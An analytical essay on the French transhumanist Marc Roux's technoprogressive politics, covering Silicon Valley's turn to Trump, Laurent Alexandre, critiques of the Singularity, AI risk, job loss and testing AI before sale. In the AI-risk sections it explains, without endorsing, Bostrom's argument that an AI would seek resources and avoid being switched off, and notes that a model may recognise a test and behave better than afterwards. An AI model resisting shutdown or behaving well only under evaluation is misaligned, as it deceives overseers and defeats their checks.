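The majority Roux claims is good evidence that a transhumanist can belong to the left, but weak evidence of which technologies people will get or on what terms. To influence those outcomes, he would have to persuade parties, unions and ministries, where hardly anyone is a transhumanist. He could do so without converting them, since a socialist health minister could fund research on ageing for ordinary reasons.

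Dorthe warns about the acronym GAFA, the usual French name for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. He argues that it makes fiercely competing companies with different businesses look like a single force that no state can resist. Governments that want to act have to deal with particular companies under particular tax and privacy laws. He says French transhumanists are wary of the term, but Roux used it three times in his 2017 lecture, once extending it to Microsoft, Oracle and IBM.

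### Silicon Valley and the second Trump administration

Thiel was unusual among technology investors in supporting Trump in 2016, but many others in the industry joined him during the 2024 campaign. Nardon (2025), writing for the French foreign policy institute IFRI, puts him among the first to rally, with the investors David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Elon Musk declared his support only after the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, and Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos came last. Pajot (2025), also for IFRI, describes a spectacular rise in the power of Silicon Valley's most radical figures. Roux had expected the opposite in 2017, when he suggested that wealth and responsibility had forced the former young rebels to watch what they said.

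Stefan Herbrechter, a theorist of posthumanism, believes that transhumanism is now in power. In *Vers la déconstruction du transhumanisme*, he describes the American government as a mixture of neoliberal economics, far-right populism and transhumanist euphoria about technology. He calls for a "critical posthumanism" with feminist, anti-colonial and ecological roots, which would take apart humanism itself because he regards it as part of the problem. This rules out Roux's technoprogressivism, which Roux presents as an extension of humanism.

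Herbrechter treats Musk as representative of all transhumanism. His evidence is Musk's rockets, satellites, robots and plans for other planets, very little of which concerns human enhancement. Musk also left the government at the end of May 2025, which a theory of transhumanism in power would have to explain.

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier gives a more careful account in *La Silicon Valley a-t-elle peur du genre ?*. She finds two common explanations of the alliance with Trump too simple: that it is the logical outcome of authoritarian digital cultures, and that it follows from a conservatism within libertarian thought. Transhumanists challenge the limits of the body and the traditional family, which should make them poor allies for conservatives. Yet they also reject feminist ideas about the cyborg, and can reproduce conventional ideas about men and women. Her account helps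 Roux insofar as it implies that transhumanism has no fixed politics. But it also implies that a wish to overcome nature doesn't lead people to the left, though he sometimes seems to hope it does.

The alliance between reactionaries and technology enthusiasts may be shallow. The journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet argue in La Grande Conversation's *L'avenir du technofascisme* (2026) that common enemies unite the two groups, rather than common principles. Their interviewer, Henri Verdier, remarked that the American security strategy of November 2025, which attacked Europe's moral decadence and supported nationalist parties, was very different from Silicon Valley transhumanism.

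None of this makes Roux's position easier to defend in France. Lamy (2025), in *Le technomasculinisme comme moteur du néo-impérialisme*, finds an ideology of domination by white, technically skilled men that extends from Silicon Valley to the White House and the Pentagon. Her article appeared in ATTAC's own journal, so its readers are people Roux would hope to win over. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Rejoignez-nous sur BAO !* treats left-wing and right-wing technocracy as versions of the same thing. No reply from Roux or AFT-Technoprog to the events of 2025 and 2026 has turned up. He could fairly say that he identified Thiel's politics eight years earlier, but he would also have to say what follows when the makers of "le transhumanisme réel" are close to a government he expects to regulate them.

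### Laurent Alexandre

The French public knows transhumanism more through Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who spoke at TransVision 2014, than through Roux. In 2017 Roux counted him among the convinced transhumanists who avoid the word for strategic reasons. Alexandre rejects the label and says he is raising an alarm, but critics ignore this, and CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme* calls him a zealous apostle of the movement. Roux's complaint that critics rely on the California of the past therefore leaves out Alexandre, a more recent source of their hostility.

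Alexandre and AFT-Technoprog were on warm terms at first. He published *La mort de la mort* in 2011, and when he spoke at an AFT-Technoprog conference that June, Roux said it was the book he would have liked to write. Some of the group's leaders hoped for money from Alexandre. In 2015, according to Dorthe, one of them reckoned Alexandre had done ten times more work for the cause than all of them together, though others already distrusted his free-market politics.

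In January 2017 Alexandre told a Swiss newspaper that unenhanced humanity would disappear and that this was no loss, because "we have no need of individuals with reduced cognitive capacities". The leaders discussed condemning him, but did so only in March 2018, after he urged gifted women to have more children and *Le Monde* treated him as a typical transhumanist. In a statement, they called his language elitist and aggressive, and asked the media to stop confusing him with the movement. That June he debated Testart, who said that eugenics was another word for transhumanism. Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018) reports that Alexandre didn't deny it.

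Roux and Alexandre both want longer lives and expect biotechnology to provide them, but they differ over whether people have a choice. Alexandre sometimes calls for regulation, yet he insists that nobody can stop or even slow the coming wave of technology. He describes a contest of intelligence among Europe, China and the United States, and between humans and machines. He sees people with weaker minds as a handicap in this contest, whereas Roux regards inborn inequality as an injustice that society should help people overcome. In the novels Alexandre wrote with David Angevin, Europe has sunk into poverty because it gave in to the precautionary principle, which Roux defends.

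## The Singularity, AI risk and public control of AI

Alexandre says that nobody can slow the coming wave of AI, and Singularitarians expect it to remake civilisation. In his 2017 lecture, Roux rejected the Singularitarians' prediction on behalf of his association. The Singularity looked to him mostly like "une eschatologie spirituelle", a religious doctrine of last things, and he said its historical foundations had no substance. He objected above all to the way its supporters generalise Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He said they used the law like a mantra, and that it had begun to break down.

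The French futurist Joël de Rosnay (2015) had already compared the Singularity to old notions of the apocalypse and the final judgment, and denied that Moore's law applies to AI. Writing in Quebec, Leroux and Larivée (2025) later objected to the word in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*. They think futurists borrowed it from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, to make science fiction look scientific.

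The word "Singularity" covers at least three claims, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the others. Kurzweil holds that technology improves along accelerating curves. Vinge argued that people can't predict what happens once minds greater than their own exist. The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Roux defined the Singularity much as Vinge did, but aimed most of his objections at Kurzweil.

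### Kurzweil's curves

A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as part of a longer curve that began with mechanical calculators and that he expects to continue in some new technology when silicon reaches its limit. Roux had good reason to distrust this, because the early part of an exponential curve looks just like the early part of an S-shaped one, which flattens when growth meets an obstacle. We can't tell from decades of doubling which curve we are on.

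Roux, a historian by training, didn't say which historical argument he found so weak. He may have meant Kurzweil's charts of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, in which the gaps keep shrinking. Anyone who makes such a chart knows the recent past in more detail and will probably pick more events from it. The gaps would then shrink even if the pace of change had been steady.

His remark about Moore's law is less useful against forecasts of AI. Leroux and Larivée report that the head of the chip company Nvidia said the law no longer held, while the head of Intel said it did, and that both companies had new processors to sell. They add that running many processors in parallel can make up for the limits of each one. Developers can also buy more chips and improve their algorithms, so AI can advance quickly even if transistors shrink slowly.

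Leroux and Larivée are also suspicious of how the predicted dates change, but their examples are poor. They say Vinge first predicted 2023 and later corrected himself to 2030. Both dates come from the same 1993 essay, in which Vinge expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said a date after 2030 would surprise him. They also say Kurzweil moved his date from 2045 to 2030, but he keeps 2045 in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

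### Vinge's limit and Good's explosion

Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what lies beyond the Singularity doesn't depend on a growth curve, so Roux's objections to Moore's law and to Singularitarian history don't affect it. A weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster. Roux's comparison with religion works better, though for a reason he didn't mention. Vinge's claim implies that nobody can promise immortality after the Singularity. But the claim is easy to overstate, because the weak player can still predict who will win. A government might likewise know enough about a powerful AI to see that it is dangerous without knowing what it would do.

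Good's explosion depends on how quickly each generation of AI can produce the next. Suppose the first takes two years to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The times are then two years, one year, six months and so on, so any number of generations would fit within four years. This would be a singularity in something like the mathematical sense, unlike Kurzweil's exponential curve, which has no special point. But if every generation takes two years, progress stays steady, and if the problems get harder faster than the AI improves, progress slows.

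By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the research that goes into their successors, so self-improvement is no longer only a thought experiment. But the share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI instantly did a quarter of the work in a twelve-month project where each stage has to wait for the one before, people would still need nine months for the rest. Progress would be a third faster, which is valuable but far from an intelligence explosion. Much larger gains would require AI to take over nearly all the stages, including those that wait on experiments or the supply of chips.

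The Singularity's resemblance to religious eschatology may explain why some people believe in it too readily, and it is a good reason to ask them for evidence. But the resemblance doesn't settle whether the Singularity will happen, or help us estimate how long the next generation of AI will take to build.

### Strong AI as a danger

Later in the same lecture, Roux said that fears about strong AI ("IA forte") were probably the best example of technoprogressives' attention to risk. He didn't define the term, but he seems to have meant AI that equals or surpasses people in general. He credited Nick Bostrom's ten years of work, and the book *Superintelligence* (2014), with supplying the arguments behind the warnings of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates in 2015. He slightly exaggerated the book's role, since Hawking had published a warning about AI two months before it came out.

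Roux's position is consistent because Bostrom's case doesn't depend on Moore's law or a predicted date. Bostrom's central argument is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could pursue a pointless or harmful goal. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" partly because of its millenarian overtones, which is close to Roux's own complaint.

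Bostrom, however, took the intelligence explosion seriously. In *Superintelligence* he describes a system's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system supplies much of that effort itself, each gain can speed up the next, unless the difficulty rises just as fast. Roux dismissed the Singularity as a whole while praising a book that defends one part of it, Good's intelligence explosion. He could have accepted that part without changing his politics, and it would have strengthened his case for public control, because a government that waited for an explosion to begin might have very little time to act.

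Concern about strong AI is also a poor way to tell technoprogressives from Singularitarians. Rudolf and Florence, in *Positive visions for AI*, trace the AI safety movement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list called SL4, who discussed an intelligence explosion and hoped to bring one about. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares now warn that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction. But Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* argues that they would also regard never building it as a catastrophe, because they want a controllable version to take humanity to utopia. This is a hostile reading, but it fits the movement's origins.

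Musk is an even stranger person to cite in support of a left-wing position. Leroux and Larivée find it suspicious that the people who warn about AI also invest enormous sums in it, and they borrow the image of the "pompier pyromane", the firefighter who starts fires, from the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. Musk's investments mean that he and Roux could agree about the danger and still disagree about who should own the technology, but they are not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

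### Jobs, income and persons who are not human

The Technoprogressive Declaration, which Hughes published, is more distinctive on the economy. It states that AI and robotics "increasingly destroy more jobs than they create" and calls for radical economic reform. Its signatories wanted to free everyone from having to work and guarantee them an income, healthcare and lifelong education. They also promised solidarity with organisations that defend workers and the unemployed.

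The Declaration doesn't say who would pay. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company replaces 1,000 employees, each paid €30,000 a year, with an AI system that costs €5 million a year. It saves €25 million a year, and the state could give each former employee €12,000 a year for less than half of that. But the state might not be able to collect the money, especially if the profits go to an AI supplier in another country. The former employees can also no longer strike. Their income now depends on winning elections, which makes the democratic half of the technoprogressive programme more important to them.

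There would be a case for guaranteed income even if AI created as many jobs as it destroyed. People would still lose work in one place and lack the skills for new jobs elsewhere, and an income would help them retrain. It would also suit Roux's hope that people with longer lives could start over several times.

Another clause calls for extending rights to "all persons, human or not", but doesn't define a person. Roux's own views don't rule out including AI. In 2017 he said that consciousness on a non-biological substrate didn't seem impossible in the long run, and he hoped that contact with artificial and animal intelligence would enrich people. He didn't discuss what rights an artificial person should have. His association, AFT-Technoprog, is still interested in the subject. Its *Café-Débat* (2026) announces a discussion led by a secondary-school student who had written a manifesto for equality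 between humans and AI.

These clauses are hard to reconcile. If all persons should be free from toil and some machines are persons, people can't make those machines do the work that was supposed to free everyone else. The Declaration promises an income only to human beings, so an artificial person would have rights but no means of support. Voting would be harder still, because a company that copied an artificial person a million times could gain a million votes. Technoprogressives could avoid the problem by building only machines that aren't conscious, but no one can reliably tell which machines those are.

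The Declaration asks technoprogressives to teach the movements already working on existential risk about threats "they don't yet take seriously". It doesn't name superintelligence among those threats. Its remedy is transnational cooperation, which makes sense for AI because a country with strict rules gains little safety if a less careful one builds the same system.

### A later view from the French association

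No statement by Roux on AI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 has turned up. His association's website has carried a contributor's article on what transhumanists think of AI, but nothing in it can be credited to Roux. The article dates from October 2023 or later, because it mentions the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which appeared that month.

The contributor finds five positions among transhumanists:

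- AI poses little or no existential risk and will bring great benefits. Ben Goertzel, the president of Humanity+, is the example.
- The risk is high but worth taking, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is said to believe.
- Machines may naturally succeed humanity. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Musk of "speciesism" for preferring humans.
- Technology should advance as fast as possible, the view of "effective accelerationists" such as Andreessen.
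- Developers should slow down or stop, which the contributor associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

The contributor reports that AI safety researchers put the probability of human extinction at 30% on average. People who already take the danger seriously are more likely to enter that field, so this average can't be taken to represent AI researchers in general. The contributor also writes that Amodei puts the chance of extinction within five years at 25%, but Amodei has used that figure in public for the chance that things go very badly, which covers much more than extinction.

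The list sorts people by how dangerous they think AI is and how fast they want it to arrive. It has no category for technoprogressives, who mainly ask who controls AI and who benefits from it. Goertzel and Yudkowsky could disagree completely about extinction and still hold the same view of public ownership. Several people on the list may not call themselves transhumanists, so it describes a debate in the technology industry at least as well as it describes the transhumanist movement.

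The contributor argues against enhancing people so that they can compete with AI. Alexandre wants stronger minds for the job market, but AI doesn't sleep, thinks much faster than people and can copy itself. The contributor compares this to the arrival of tractors, when society reorganised work rather than fitting people with giant wheels. Musk hopes to merge people with AI through brain implants, but AI will probably surpass humans before most people have an implant, and a hostile AI might hack the implants. Yudkowsky has suggested making people intelligent enough to solve the AI safety problem, but there is probably too little time for that too, since a child genetically enhanced today would need about twenty years to grow up.

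The tractor comparison is a good argument against Alexandre's race, but it makes the alternative, reorganising work, look too easy. Farm workers replaced by tractors could move to factories and offices. If AI did those jobs too, reorganising work would mean supporting people who could no longer sell their labour, which again raises the question of who pays. The contributor also argues that people should be free to refuse enhancement without society leaving them behind, and Roux would surely agree.

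The article concludes that we should design AI that "aligns with our values". This is notable for a transhumanist website because it puts the safety of machines ahead of the improvement of people. The article leaves open whose values are "ours". An AI that obeyed its owner would be aligned in one sense, but it could still help that owner dismiss workers or dominate a market. Technoprogressives therefore need public control of AI even if engineers solve alignment.

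### Testing an AI model before sale

Roux called for more risk studies of new technologies in general before they are sold. Applied to the most capable AI models, this rule would require developers to test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and to keep them off the market until the results were good enough.

If the model does nothing dangerous in 3,000 test tasks, a standard statistical rule lets testers say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand similar tasks. If customers give it a million such tasks a day, that still allows for almost 1,000 dangerous failures daily. Testers could run more trials, but customers will think of tasks that the testers didn't. And unlike a drug, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test than afterwards.

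A drug also does little harm while it sits in a laboratory, whereas an AI model can do harm before anyone buys it if its developer uses it internally, connects it to the internet or lets someone steal it. A rule about sale comes too late to prevent that harm. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that in October 2025 more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is "reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". The condition of public buy-in resembles Roux's demand for the widest possible debate. His precautionary principle could justify such a ban, but he had asked only for tests before sale.

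Good regulation alone would not make AI fair. Officials could have the power to inspect models, fine developers and keep models off the market, but the developer of an approved model could still charge a price that only large companies can afford. Strict tests may even favour the richest developers, who can most easily pay for them. The Declaration calls for both good regulation and universal access, and a government would need separate laws and funding for each.

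Universal access is also riskier for AI than for medicine. A therapy that adds ten healthy years to one patient's life doesn't endanger other patients, but if everyone receives an AI model that can help design a weapon, a few people may use it for that. A technoprogressive might have to restrict access to the most dangerous systems and distribute the income they produce instead.
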